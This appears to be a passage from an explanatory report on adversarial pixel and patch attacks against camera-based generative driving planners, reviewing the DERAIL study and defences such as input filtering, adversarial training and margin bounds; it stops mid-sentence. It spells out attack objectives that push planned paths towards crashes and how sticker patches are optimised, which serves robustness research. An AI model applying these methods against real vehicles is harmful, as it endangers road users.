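# Do adversarial training and input preprocessing protect generative driving planners from pixel and patch attacks?

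## What is a generative driving planner, and how can an image attack it?

A generative driving planner is a neural network that takes in camera images, generates several trajectories the car could follow over the next few seconds, scores them, and outputs the one with the highest score. This is a form of end-to-end driving, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path, replacing separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their motion and planning around them.

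Because the planner's decision depends on images, someone who can alter the images may be able to alter the decision. A small change computed to mislead a neural network can change its output even though a person would hardly notice the difference in the image. An attacked planner can output a path into another car or off the road. Engineers have two standard defences. Input preprocessing alters each image before it reaches the planner, for instance by blurring it or adding noise, in the hope of destroying the attack. Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data so that the network learns to give the right output anyway.

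### One decision, step by step

Earlier end-to-end planners produced a single path. This works badly when several different actions are reasonable, because training pulls the output towards their average (Yin, Ju and colleagues, 2026, *DiffRefiner*). For example, if a car could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two paths runs into the obstacle. Planners with many candidate paths avoid this problem by keeping the options separate and choosing one.

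*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the direct evidence on attacks against these planners, and it breaks the planner's decision into five stages. Suppose a car is closing in on a slower van in its lane.

1. Three forward-facing cameras each deliver an image. Software crops the images and joins them into one wide picture, and an encoder network turns that picture into an internal feature map, a grid of numbers laid out like a view of the road from above. The numbers stand for what the network has extracted about each area, though a person could not read "van, twelve metres ahead" off them.
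2. The planner sets out its candidate trajectories. Each is a short series of future positions. Some brake behind the van, some change lane, and some carry on at full speed.
3. The scoring head, a further part of the network, uses the feature map to give every candidate a number. Say that braking gets 4.1, changing lane 3.6 and carrying on 2.9.
4. The planner takes the highest number, so the car brakes.
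5. Nothing happens at the fifth stage. A safety check on the chosen path could sit here, but the planners under test have none.

The margin is the difference in score between the chosen candidate and a given rival. In this invented example, braking beats carrying on by a margin of 1.2. An attacker only needs to shift the two scores relative to each other by slightly more than 1.2, in favor of carrying on, to make the car follow a smooth path into the van. How easily an image change can do this is discussed later. The planner also receives the car's speed and acceleration and a simple route command such as "left" or "straight", which an attack on the images does not change.

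### Where the candidates come from

Two designs recur in the attack literature. The first is DiffusionDrive (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, so it can start from pure noise and turn it, step by step, into something new, here a trajectory. When Liao and colleagues applied ordinary diffusion to driving, it needed 20 denoising steps and slowed the planner from 60 images a second to 7. Different random starts also produced nearly the same path, so generating several candidates gave the planner little to choose between.

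Their remedy was to start closer to the goal. A clustering algorithm sorted the human drives in the training data into 20 typical manoeuvres, called anchors. The planner adds a little noise to each anchor and denoises from there:

$$\tau_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,a_k + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;n$$

Here $a_k$ is the k-th anchor, $n$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha$ is a number close to 1, so the result keeps most of the anchor. The planner then needs only two denoising steps to produce 20 trajectories adapted to the scene, each with a confidence score, and it selects the one with the highest score. It processes 45 images per second on a consumer graphics card.

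For every recorded human drive, training marks the anchor nearest to the human's path as right and the other 19 as wrong. The scoring head therefore learns which manoeuvre a human would have picked, and learns about crashes only indirectly. Training also does not correct the shape of the other 19 candidates. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) notes that the original model consequently produces poor trajectories alongside good ones. Even in ordinary driving, only the scores keep the car from following the poor ones.

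The second design skips the drawing of paths and works from a fixed list, or vocabulary, of thousands of trajectories that is the same in every scene. Only the scores depend on the images. GTRS, short for Generalized Trajectory Scoring, is the main example. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, describe it as a family of networks, and a combination of six of them won a 2025 driving-planner competition. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked three variants of GTRS along with DiffusionDrive, and describe the four planners like this:

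| Planner | Candidate trajectories | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 anchors, refined in two steps | one head: confidence |
| GTRS-DP | list of 4,096 | one head: likeness to human driving |
| GTRS-Aug | list of 8,192 | several heads, including collision and road-edge predictions |
| GTRS-Dense | list of 16,384 | the same several heads |

The extra heads in the last two rows predict whether a candidate would hit something, leave the drivable area, come too close to other traffic or make good progress. These predictions are learned estimates based on the same feature map as everything else, so they are not an independent safety check. The collision head, for example, does not measure the distance to the van. If an attack corrupts the feature map so that the van barely registers, the collision head also loses the information it needs to predict a collision.

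The table should be read with caution, because Li and colleagues describe their own system differently. In their account, DP is a generator that draws 100 new trajectories by diffusion and leaves the choice to a separate scorer. GTRS-Dense trains on 16,384 trajectories, but by default it scores a list of 8,192 plus those 100 new ones. Bouzidi and colleagues are also inconsistent about list length, and elsewhere give a range of 4,096 to 8,192 for GTRS-Dense and GTRS-Aug. It would therefore be unwise to attribute a difference between two GTRS variants to the length of their lists. Both designs still pick the trajectory with the highest learned score.

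This report uses "generative" more broadly than some papers do. Yin and colleagues reserve the word for diffusion and call the scoring of a fixed list "discriminative". Bouzidi and colleagues use the broader sense, which groups planners by how they make the final choice, the part under attack. List-scoring is still in use. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) relies on it entirely, and builds a very large list by combining a smaller set of routes with a set of speed profiles.

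### Why nothing checks the chosen path

A check at the fifth stage would use ordinary code, with no learned components, to test whether the chosen path crosses space occupied by another vehicle, leaves the road, or requires a turn the car cannot make. Bouzidi and colleagues report that none of the four planners has such a check.

These planners omit post-processing partly because they are research models, and researchers compare them by the quality of the path the network itself produces. Liao and colleagues present the lack of post-processing as a merit, since DiffusionDrive beat a rival that adjusted its scores afterwards. A practical obstacle is that a geometric check needs the actual positions of other vehicles and road edges, and Bouzidi and colleagues concede that this requires a reliable source of that information while the car is driving. If the source were another network using the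 same cameras, the attacker could target it too.

A manufacturer might well put an independent check, such as one that uses radar, between the planner and the steering. A complete car could therefore withstand attacks better than the planner does when tested alone.

### Changing every pixel a little, or a few pixels a lot

A pixel attack adds a faint pattern to the camera image. Write $I$ for the image, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ for the pattern. The attacked image is

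$$\tilde I = \mathrm{clamp}(I + \delta,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The clamp keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the right limits every value in $\delta$ to between −ε and ε. The usual budget ε is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which is hard to see. But the front camera in these tests has 900 by 1,600 pixels with three colours each, and the attacker may change all 4.3 million values independently.

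To carry out this attack, the attacker needs access to the car's electronics to alter the feed between the camera and the planner. Bouzidi and colleagues assume the attacker has this access, but by default can alter only the front camera's images. In their main experiments, they compute a new pattern for every image, which takes one to two seconds and is too slow for a live attack on a moving car. They also test a single pattern, computed beforehand and added to every image, which avoids this delay.

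A patch attack reverses the terms. The attacker may use any colours at all, but only inside a small area, such as a sticker on the back of a vehicle. In symbols,

$$\tilde I = \mathcal{A}(\delta, I, b)$$

where $\delta$ is now the printed pattern, $b$ gives its position and size in the picture, and $\mathcal{A}$ pastes it in. The attacker needs no access to the car's electronics, only a surface that the cameras will pick up. In exchange, one pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker optimises it under random rotations, shifts and changes of size.

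Bouzidi and colleagues call this attack physical, but they pasted the pattern onto recorded images with software rather than printing it. They placed it over the nearest suitable vehicle between 5 and 10 metres ahead, at half the height and half the width of the vehicle's outline, and left out scenes with no such vehicle. Real stickers also have to work despite glare, dirt and the limits of a printer, so the simulated attack is in some respects easier than a real one.

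Both attacks are white-box: the attacker computes them with full access to the model's weights, the millions of numbers set by training. This is realistic enough for these planners; Liao and colleagues, for example, published DiffusionDrive's code and weights. To attack a commercial car, the attacker would first have to steal the model, or build the attack on a similar one and hope that it also works on the car's. Bouzidi and colleagues chose the white-box setting because it is the strongest access a defender should plan for. An attacker who uses a sticker needs the weights only while designing it. If the finished sticker works, it does so without any further access to the model.

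The weights matter because they let the attacker compute a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much a chosen quantity would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In a procedure called gradient ascent, the attacker picks a quantity to increase, such as how far ahead the planned path runs regardless of traffic, then repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it and trims any change that exceeds the budget. The planner's last step, choosing the highest-scoring candidate, makes this difficult because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the winner unchanged, and the gradient is then zero. Bouzidi and colleagues get around this by using a weighted average of all the candidates, in which high-scoring ones count for more. They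 use the average only to compute the attack, and measure the damage with the planner making its normal choice.

### How NAVSIM turns a path into a score

Measuring the damage from an attack requires a benchmark, and nearly all work on these planners uses NAVSIM, which has about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes recorded in real city traffic. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, excludes easy scenes, in which a car could simply hold its speed and direction. On the remaining test scenes, holding speed and direction scores about 0.21 out of 1, while the human drivers score 0.95.

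In each scene the planner receives the sensor data once and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then drives a virtual car along that path, updating ten times a second, while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The result is the PDM score, named after an older rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\mathrm{PDM} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

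*NC*, "no at-fault collision", is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it causes one with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a stationary object. *DAC*, drivable-area compliance, is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves it. The fraction averages three less critical qualities: progress along the route compared with what a safe planner could have made (*EP*), a safe time gap to other traffic throughout (*TTC*), and comfort (*C*).

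In the van example, the braking path avoids the van, stays on the road, makes 90% of the possible progress, keeps its distance and is comfortable. It scores 1 × 1 × (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.96. The path that continues at speed makes full progress and is just as comfortable, but it closes the gap and hits the van. Its fraction is (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58, but the collision multiplies that by zero, so the path scores 0 despite its marks for progress and comfort.

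Published figures are averages over many scenes, often multiplied by 100. Nine scenes like the braking one and a single crash average 0.86, which looks respectable even though the car crashed in one scene out of ten, so the collision rate is worth checking separately. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that readers cannot recover the overall score by putting averaged components into the formula. In the ten-scene example, that would give 0.83 instead of 0.86.

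DiffusionDrive's 88.1 was a record in 2025. *Driving on Registers* (2026) has since reported 94.6 for a newer planner with additional training data, which is practically equal to the human drivers' score. The attack study's scores under attack are best compared with its own unattacked scores rather than with these, because Bouzidi and colleagues ran their main experiments on half of the test recordings and write the formula with an extra term for driving in the right direction that the official version lacks.

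NAVSIM misses some of the harm an attack can do. If another car hits the planner's car from behind, NAVSIM does not count it as the planner's fault, so an attack that causes sudden braking on a busy road lowers the planner's scores for progress and comfort but little else. Bouzidi and colleagues call the evaluation "closed-loop", which usually means that the planner keeps reacting to the results of its own driving, but in NAVSIM the planner never gets a second image. *NAVSIM* lists the build-up of errors among the things the simulation leaves out. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, NAVSIM v2, that partly addresses this. It adds a second round with artificial images rendered from places near where the first path might have ended, which tests whether a planner can recover from a deviation, but the attack study used the original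 score.

NAVSIM tests a planner on the path it plans from a single image, which can overstate or understate the harm an attack would do. It follows a bad path for four seconds, whereas a real car replans many times a second and would abandon that path as soon as a clean image came in. But if an intruder altered every image, or a sticker stayed on the vehicle ahead, the car would get no clean images. Small errors could then add up over a drive, which NAVSIM scores don't measure.

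## How badly do undefended planners fail under pixel attacks?

To judge a defence, we need to know how much damage an attack does without one. The best figures for undefended generative driving planners come from the main experiment of Bouzidi and colleagues, who call their attack DERAIL. They altered only the front camera's images, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, and refined the pattern for each scene in 20 gradient steps.

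| Planner | PDM score | Fall in score | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 → 0.37 | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 → 0.16 | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 → 0.22 | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 → 0.50 | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

The three GTRS planners crash in 8 to 11% of scenes even without an attack. The attack itself adds 18 percentage points of collisions for GTRS-Dense and between 35 and 40 for each of the others. Collisions are only part of the damage. GTRS-DP left the road in 60% of scenes, so at least that share of its plans scored zero. (The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in the results that number is GTRS-DP's off-road rate.)

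Bouzidi and colleagues credit the relative robustness of GTRS-Dense to its several scoring heads. But they say GTRS-Aug has the same heads, and it lost 73% of its score, so something else must contribute. The attacks also raised the share of GTRS-Dense's plans with uncomfortable jerks or acceleration from 1% to 43%, a failure the collision rate doesn't measure.

Random noise does very little damage, even when it changes pixels more than DERAIL does. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the camera images of other planners on the same benchmark, most of them built on large vision-language models. A typical colour value moved by more than twice DERAIL's maximum. The worst-affected planner lost about 2.5 points out of 100, and most lost about one point or less. DERAIL does far more damage with smaller changes because it moves each pixel in the direction that the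 gradient gives.

The attack also works with a much smaller budget than usual. On GTRS-Aug, a budget of 2/255 still produced collisions in 30% of scenes, compared with roughly 10% without an attack. The rate rose to 51% at 8/255 but only to 54% at 32/255.

Attacking the front camera does the most damage, though DiffusionDrive depends on that camera less than the other planners do. In a smaller test, changing only the left camera's image cut DiffusionDrive's score by 51%, compared with 58% for the front camera. The GTRS planners' scores fell by 7 to 19% when a side camera was attacked and by 47 to 74% when the front camera was.

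### A precomputed pattern, and a worse one than the table shows

A single precomputed pattern is the more practical threat to a moving car, and it still cut scores by 28% for GTRS-Dense, 42% for DiffusionDrive, 51% for GTRS-Aug and 76% for GTRS-DP. Bouzidi and colleagues do not describe testing the pattern on scenes other than those used to compute it, so it might do less harm on other roads.

The GTRS-DP result is odd because the patterns computed separately for each image cut its score by 74%, slightly less than the single pattern did. The single pattern was within the per-image attack's budget, so the search must have missed more harmful patterns in at least some scenes. This may be because Bouzidi and colleagues ran short of memory and reduced the number of paths GTRS-DP generates from 100 to 4 while computing the attack. More computation also strengthened the attack on GTRS-Aug, where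 using 50 gradient steps instead of 20 raised the collision rate from 51% to 61%. The main table therefore shows the damage one attack achieved, and an attacker with the same access and more computation could do more damage.

NAVSIM cannot show whether such errors add up over a drive, but a study of another type of driving model gives some idea. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked SimLingo, which plans with the help of a language model, in a simulator where the car keeps reacting to what it sees. Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten test routes and hit nothing. When they altered one image in ten, it did not recover during the clean images, and it completed 17% of a route on average, with 1.5 collisions. Ten routes is a small sample, and the results are not comparable with DERAIL's because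 this attack limits how much a compressed version of the image changes, not how much each pixel changes.

### Why the attacker's goal matters

The choice of the quantity that an attack increases turns out to matter enormously. DERAIL uses the shape of the planned path. Write $x_t$ for how far forward the path has gone at time step $t$, $y_t$ for how far sideways, and $\Delta_t$ for the distance covered between one step and the next. The attack increases a weighted sum of three quantities:

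$$L_{\text{aggr}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t - \gamma \sum_t |y_t|$$

$$L_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|$$

$$L_{\text{brake}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \Delta_t + \lambda \sum_t (\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1})^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The first quantity rewards driving far ahead in a straight line, the second rewards swerving, and the third rewards slowing down and changing speed abruptly. None of them depends on where other cars are, but in traffic a path that runs far enough ahead tends to hit something.

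The three goals partly conflict, since a car cannot both speed ahead and brake. Bouzidi and colleagues measured this by leaving out one term at a time on a small set of scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 63% to 41% without the forward term, and its off-road rate fell from 41% to 4% without the sideways term. Leaving out the braking term raised collisions for three of the four planners (from 49% to 57% for GTRS-Dense), so an attacker who cares only about crashes would drop it.

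They then ran three weaker attacks with the same pixel budget on the same camera. The encoder attack changes the output of the planner's image network as much as possible, in whatever direction. The training-loss attack makes the planner's outputs as wrong as possible by the standard used in training, which includes the recorded human path and the positions of other road users. DP-Attacker also increases the training loss, but runs the planner as it runs during training, so for a diffusion planner it disrupts the removal of noise. This table gives the fall in PDM score:

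| Attack | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | −0.1% | 20.4% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Training-loss attack | 15.9% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 16.8% |
| DP-Attacker | 34.2% | 24.3% | 44.7% | 16.4% |
| DERAIL | 60.0% | 80.1% | 72.9% | 39.8% |

The encoder attack did DiffusionDrive no harm at all; its score rose very slightly. DP-Attacker was the strongest of the weaker attacks on DiffusionDrive but did only about half as much damage to GTRS-DP as the simpler training-loss attack. (Bouzidi and colleagues summarise DP-Attacker's falls as 16 to 34%, which leaves out the 44.7% for GTRS-Aug.)

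The collision rates of GTRS-Dense are more worrying for anyone testing a defence, because the weaker attacks barely raise them. It crashed in 7.9% of scenes without any attack, 5.7 to 8.0% under the three weaker attacks, and 25.8% under DERAIL. An engineer who fitted a filter to GTRS-Dense and tried only the weaker attacks would find a normal collision rate and might credit the filter, even though the rate would have been normal without it. Bouzidi and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing image filters against DERAIL.

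They also checked why DP-Attacker does less harm than DERAIL. For two recorded drives, they computed the gradient of a separate proxy for collision and compared its direction with how each attack changes the pixels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. DERAIL scored 0.35 and 0.50 on the two drives, while DP-Attacker scored −0.02 and −0.07. DP-Attacker makes the planner worse at its training task, and any crash that follows is mostly incidental. The attacks also start differently, DP-Attacker from a random pattern and DERAIL from none, but this measurement suggests that their different goals account for most of the gap in harm.

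### DP-Attacker on robot arms

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) introduces DP-Attacker, a robotics attack on diffusion policies, which are networks that control a robot by turning noise into a sequence of movements over many denoising steps. An attack on the finished movement has to trace the gradient back through all of those steps, which took about 70 seconds per attack in their test. DP-Attacker instead adds noise to a good movement, has the network estimate that noise given the altered image, and changes the image to increase the error. This took under two seconds.

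On robot arms the shortcut was also more effective. In a simulated block-lifting task, the policy succeeded every time with no attack, under random noise, and when the attack targeted the finished movement. DP-Attacker's shortcut cut the success rate to 62%. On driving planners the result is the opposite, and DERAIL does much better by attacking the finished path. The length of the denoising chain probably explains part of the difference. DiffusionDrive denoises in only two steps, so the gradient of its final path takes little compute and the shortcut offers little benefit.

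Chen and colleagues also found that attacks work better with a specific goal. When they steered the robot towards a particular bad movement, instead of just away from good ones, its success at lifting the block fell to 2%. Bouzidi and colleagues compared DERAIL only with the untargeted version of DP-Attacker. A version aimed at a chosen dangerous path might have come closer to DERAIL, so the comparison does not show how well DP-Attacker works in general.

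Chen and colleagues tested no defence, as they state in their conclusion, and they ran all their experiments in simulation. Their work provides a weaker attack for comparison, but no evidence about filters or adversarial training.

### Why a 100% success rate means little

Bouzidi and colleagues report that the DERAIL attack has a 100% success rate on every planner, and they write in their appendix that it flipped the chosen path in every scenario they evaluated. But they count an attack as successful if it lowers the PDM score at all, so a slightly slower path and a head-on crash both qualify.

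It takes little for an attack to count as successful. The encoder attack on DiffusionDrive did so in 44% of cases, even though the average score went up. A patch of random colours barely changed the average scores but had success rates of 42 to 55%, about the 50% expected by chance.

This problem is worse if, as seems likely, Bouzidi and colleagues counted a success whenever the average score fell for a whole driving log, which is one continuous recording with many scenes. They evaluated the attacks one log at a time, using half of the 136 test logs. That they also counted successes by log is an inference from the published success rates, which are all multiples of 1/70 in the main pixel experiment (95.71% is 67 out of 70, and 44.29% is 31 out of 70) and multiples of 1/10 in the smaller tests. Counting thousands of individual scenes would be very unlikely to produce such regular numbers.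 The match is imperfect, though, since half of 136 is 68, not 70.

If it is right, a 100% success rate means only that every log's average fell by some amount. An attack could reach 100% by ruining a few scenes in each log and leaving the rest unchanged.

A small change in path can also change the PDM score sharply, so some falls mean very little. Fu and colleagues had planners generate six paths for the same scene and compared the best with the worst. For one of their models, in 1.2% of scenes, the two paths stayed within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. A path that just misses a kerb or a parked car can score well while one very close to it scores zero. This is reasonable for scoring driving, but it makes "any fall" a poor test of whether an attacker has taken control.

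The average score and the collision rate are much better measures when read together. In one test on GTRS-DP, a precomputed pattern cut the average score from 0.87 to 0.09 but raised the collision rate only from 5.1% to 7.6%. Nearly all of the drop in score must have come from something else, most likely the car leaving the road, so a defence that only restored the collision rate would have recovered almost none of it.

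### Attacking a planner without its weights

All of these results assume that the attacker has the planner's weights. To see what happens otherwise, Bouzidi and colleagues computed one pattern on each planner and added it to the images of the other three. Between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family they report almost no effect, though they give no figures for these pairs. Within the GTRS family the effect was weak:

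| Pattern computed on | Planner attacked | PDM score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 → 0.78 | 6.3% → 10.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-DP | 0.87 → 0.81 | 5.1% → 11.4% |
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 → 0.80 | 11.4% → 15.2% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 → 0.81 | 11.4% → 15.2% |

The attack success rate is 100% in all four rows, including the last, where the planner lost 0.03 of its score. The collision rates are all multiples of 1/79, so this test probably covered 79 scenes. If so, each borrowed pattern caused three to five extra crashes, too few to rank the planners by how well they resist attack.

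Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to the GTRS planners sharing an image network and preparing images in the same way. DiffusionDrive uses a different image network and works at a lower resolution. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so a pattern tuned to survive one planner's resizing may not survive another's.

Evidence from older driving models roughly fits this account. In *UniAda* (2026), pixel patterns computed on one model transferred only weakly to a closely related one, for all three attacks compared. *Beyond Crash* (2026) found much stronger transfer for patches between two versions of a model that had the same type of image network but different later layers. Patches built on the first version worked about as well on the second as patches built with the second version's own weights. A manufacturer that updates its planner but keeps the image network may therefore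 remain exposed to an attack built on the old version.

Zeng and colleagues make the bolder claim that their attack, Adversarial Flow Matching, can work across models when the attacker knows only that the target contains a Transformer, a very common network component. The method compresses the image, disturbs the compressed version, and uses an image generator to turn it back into a natural-looking picture. It adjusts the disturbance to change the Transformer's internal features as much as possible, especially in the road region. This requires gradients from that Transformer, so the direct attack needs access to a large part of the model.

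With that access, the attack succeeded in 69 to 88% of cases on TransFuser, an older driving model that also uses laser scans, and in 86 to 87% on SimLingo. An attack counted as successful if the car collided, left the road or strayed too far from the lane, which is a stricter criterion than DERAIL's. When the attack had no access to TransFuser and used images computed on SimLingo instead, it succeeded against TransFuser in 12.8% of cases.

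In the other direction, from TransFuser to SimLingo, the success rate was 46.7%, but all six methods in the test scored between 45 and 51%. One of them, a recolouring method called NCF, succeeded in only 7 to 15% of cases on TransFuser, the model it was computed on, yet in 45% of cases when Zeng and colleagues passed its images to SimLingo. The most likely explanation is that SimLingo often fails on these images whatever the pattern. Zeng and colleagues give no rate for unaltered images in this test, so we can't tell how many of the failures the attacks caused.

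Neither model is among the four that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked, and the weak transfer they found is still the only direct evidence on generative planners. It comes from patterns that were not designed to transfer. They suggest but did not test several ways to improve the patterns, such as computing one pattern on several planners at once, or randomly resizing the images during the computation so that the pattern works at different resolutions.

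## Why can a small image change flip the choice, and what must a defence change?

An attack succeeds when it shifts the scores enough for a dangerous candidate to rank first. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the network reacts to small changes in its input. If engineers knew an upper limit on that reaction, they could calculate a size of pixel change below which no attack could change the choice.

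### The margin condition

Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant: the largest possible ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. A planner has two of them in a row, $L_E$ for the encoder, which turns the image into the feature map $Z$, and $L_\phi$ for the scoring head, which turns the feature map into a score $\ell_v$ for each candidate $v$. For a pixel attack with budget ε,

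$$\|\Delta Z\| \le L_E\,\varepsilon, \qquad |\Delta \ell_v| \le L_\phi\,\|\Delta Z\|$$

where $\Delta$ means "change in" and $\|\Delta Z\|$ is the overall size of the change in the features. It follows that no score can move by more than $L_\phi L_E\,\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the chosen candidate's score falls by that amount and the rival's rises by the same amount, so the margin $m$ between them shrinks by twice as much. The rival therefore cannot overtake as long as

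$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{2\,L_\phi\,L_E}$$

Suppose braking behind the van scores 4.1 and carrying on scores 3.8, a margin of 0.3, and that $L_\phi$ is 0.5 and $L_E$ is 50. The safe budget is 0.3 / (2 × 0.5 × 50) = 0.006, or about 1.5/255. No pattern that small can make the car carry on. The usual attack budget of 8/255 is about five times as large, and a change of that size could reduce the margin by up to 1.57. Some pattern within that budget might flip the choice, but we cannot tell from the condition whether one exists.

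The important margin is between the chosen trajectory and the closest dangerous one, because a list of thousands of trajectories contains many near-copies of the winner, and replacing one braking path with an almost identical one does no harm. GTRS-Dense has the longest list by Bouzidi and colleagues' count and held up best against their attack. They argue that a dense list also puts more dangerous candidates within an attacker's reach, which may be true despite this result.

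The condition covers less for DiffusionDrive because its denoising steps also use the feature map. An attack can therefore bend the chosen path without changing which anchor the planner chooses.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved an earlier version of this result for image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, with √2 in place of 2. Their constant is smaller because they limit the combined movement of all the scores, so two scores cannot both move the full distance.

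### Where DERAIL's theory goes wrong

Bouzidi and colleagues derive the same threshold but wrongly state that a feature change larger than $m/(2L_\phi)$ is "sufficient" to switch the planner to the dangerous candidate. Their proof assumes that the dangerous score rises by at least $L_\phi\|\Delta Z\|$ while the safe one falls by at least as much. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how much a score can move, and a large feature change may barely move it, for instance if it affects only the features of a building far from the road. So a change of that size is necessary for a flip but may not be enough. They make the same mistake with the pixel budget, putting the amount needed for a flip at or below $m/(2L_\phi L_E)$ when it should be at or above.

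Their own encoder attack aims for the largest possible feature change, yet it failed against DiffusionDrive, which fits this objection. The failure is not a strict counterexample, because they report neither the size of the feature changes nor the margins. They explain it by saying that DiffusionDrive still had enough margin to recover, which fits poorly with their general claim that the margins are small.

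Their theorem about denoising has a similar problem. Write $D_k$ for the distance between the attacked path and the clean one when $k$ denoising steps remain. They show that

$$D_{k-1} \le A_k\,D_k + B_k\,\|\Delta Z\|$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ depend on the noise schedule and on the sensitivity of the denoiser. If every $A_k$ is greater than 1, they conclude, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. In fact only the upper limit grows. The derivation adds the sizes of two terms that the real update subtracts from each other, so it throws away any cancellation, and a denoiser trained to pull noisy paths back towards sensible ones might well shrink an error. The natural test would be to run one planner with different numbers of steps and compare. Bouzidi and colleagues give a single figure, deviations of 2 to 5 metres with 20 steps, and no shorter run to set beside it.

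DERAIL also claims to prove that increasing its objective always moves the path towards danger. This can't be true in every scene, since driving further straight ahead on an empty road is harmless. The printed inequality also has the wrong sign, because for a car on a safe path it would mean moving away from danger.

Experiments show that the planners are still vulnerable. The same experiments also set an upper limit on the safe budget. The extra collisions on GTRS-Aug at 2/255 mean that the true safe budget must be below 2/255 in nearly a fifth of those scenes, at minimum.

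Nobody has measured the margins or sensitivity in the formula for these planners. Margins would be easy to record, because the planner already computes every score. Sensitivity is much harder to measure. Engineers can bound it by multiplying the limits of the individual layers, but the result tends to be far too high. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a limit about 40 times the highest sensitivity they could find. The budget they could guarantee was about 80 times smaller than the smallest attack that worked, which shows that a valid guarantee can still be too small to be useful.

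### Which quantity each defence changes

The formula gives a way to sort the defences.

| Defence | What it is meant to change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Input preprocessing | size of the image change that reaches the encoder | some patterns pass through |
| Adversarial training | sensitivity and margins | covers the kinds of attack used in training |
| Limits on sensitivity | $L_E$ and $L_\phi$ | costs accuracy |
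| Margin-widening training | $m$ | scores may simply get larger |
| Check of the chosen path | nothing in the formula; it acts after a flip | needs trustworthy positions |

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the increases and decreases in a speckled pattern largely cancel out, but a pattern that brightens a broad area evenly passes through at almost full strength. In the worst case, blurring does not reduce ε at all, and it may narrow the margins by removing detail the planner needs. Adversarial training lowers the harm from the attacks it trains on, but it does not establish any value for $L_E$ or $L_\phi$. Experiments are needed to measure how much filters and adversarial training help in practice.

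Bouzidi and colleagues suggest four further defences but test none of them: limiting the encoder's sensitivity, making the denoising shorter or more resistant to disturbance, training for wider margins, and adding a geometric check after the scoring head. The case for shorter denoising is the weakest, because it relies on the theorem that gives only an upper bound on the error, and because DiffusionDrive already uses only two denoising steps.

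Wider margins help only if sensitivity doesn't rise with them. Multiplying every score in the van example by ten raises the margin to 3, but it also raises $L_\phi$ to 5, so the safe budget is still 0.006. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues' method adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the score of every wrong answer, where $c$ is the budget the engineer wants to guarantee and $L$ is the current calculated limit on the network's sensitivity. The right answer must still score highest after this addition, and scaling up all the scores scales up the added amount too. A planner would need a modified version that adds this amount to the scores of dangerous candidates but not to those of harmless near-copies of the right one.

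This defence makes the planner less flexible. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function. Such a planner would drive the same trajectory in every scene, so no image attack could change its output, but it would be useless for driving.

Work on language models suggests that limiting sensitivity can greatly reduce accuracy in large networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes a model of 145 million parameters whose calculated limit on sensitivity was held below 10. It predicted the next piece of text correctly 21% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline took a limit of $10^{264}$. Dividing any realistic margin by that number leaves a guarantee of practically zero, although the true sensitivity was surely far lower. Driving planners are different networks with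 a different task, so the trade-off could be milder for them, but nobody has shown that it is.

### Guarantees from added noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without calculating a Lipschitz constant. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and takes the answer that wins most often. A small change to the image hardly affects which noisy copies are likely to occur, so it can shift the vote only slightly. If the leading answer wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change smaller than

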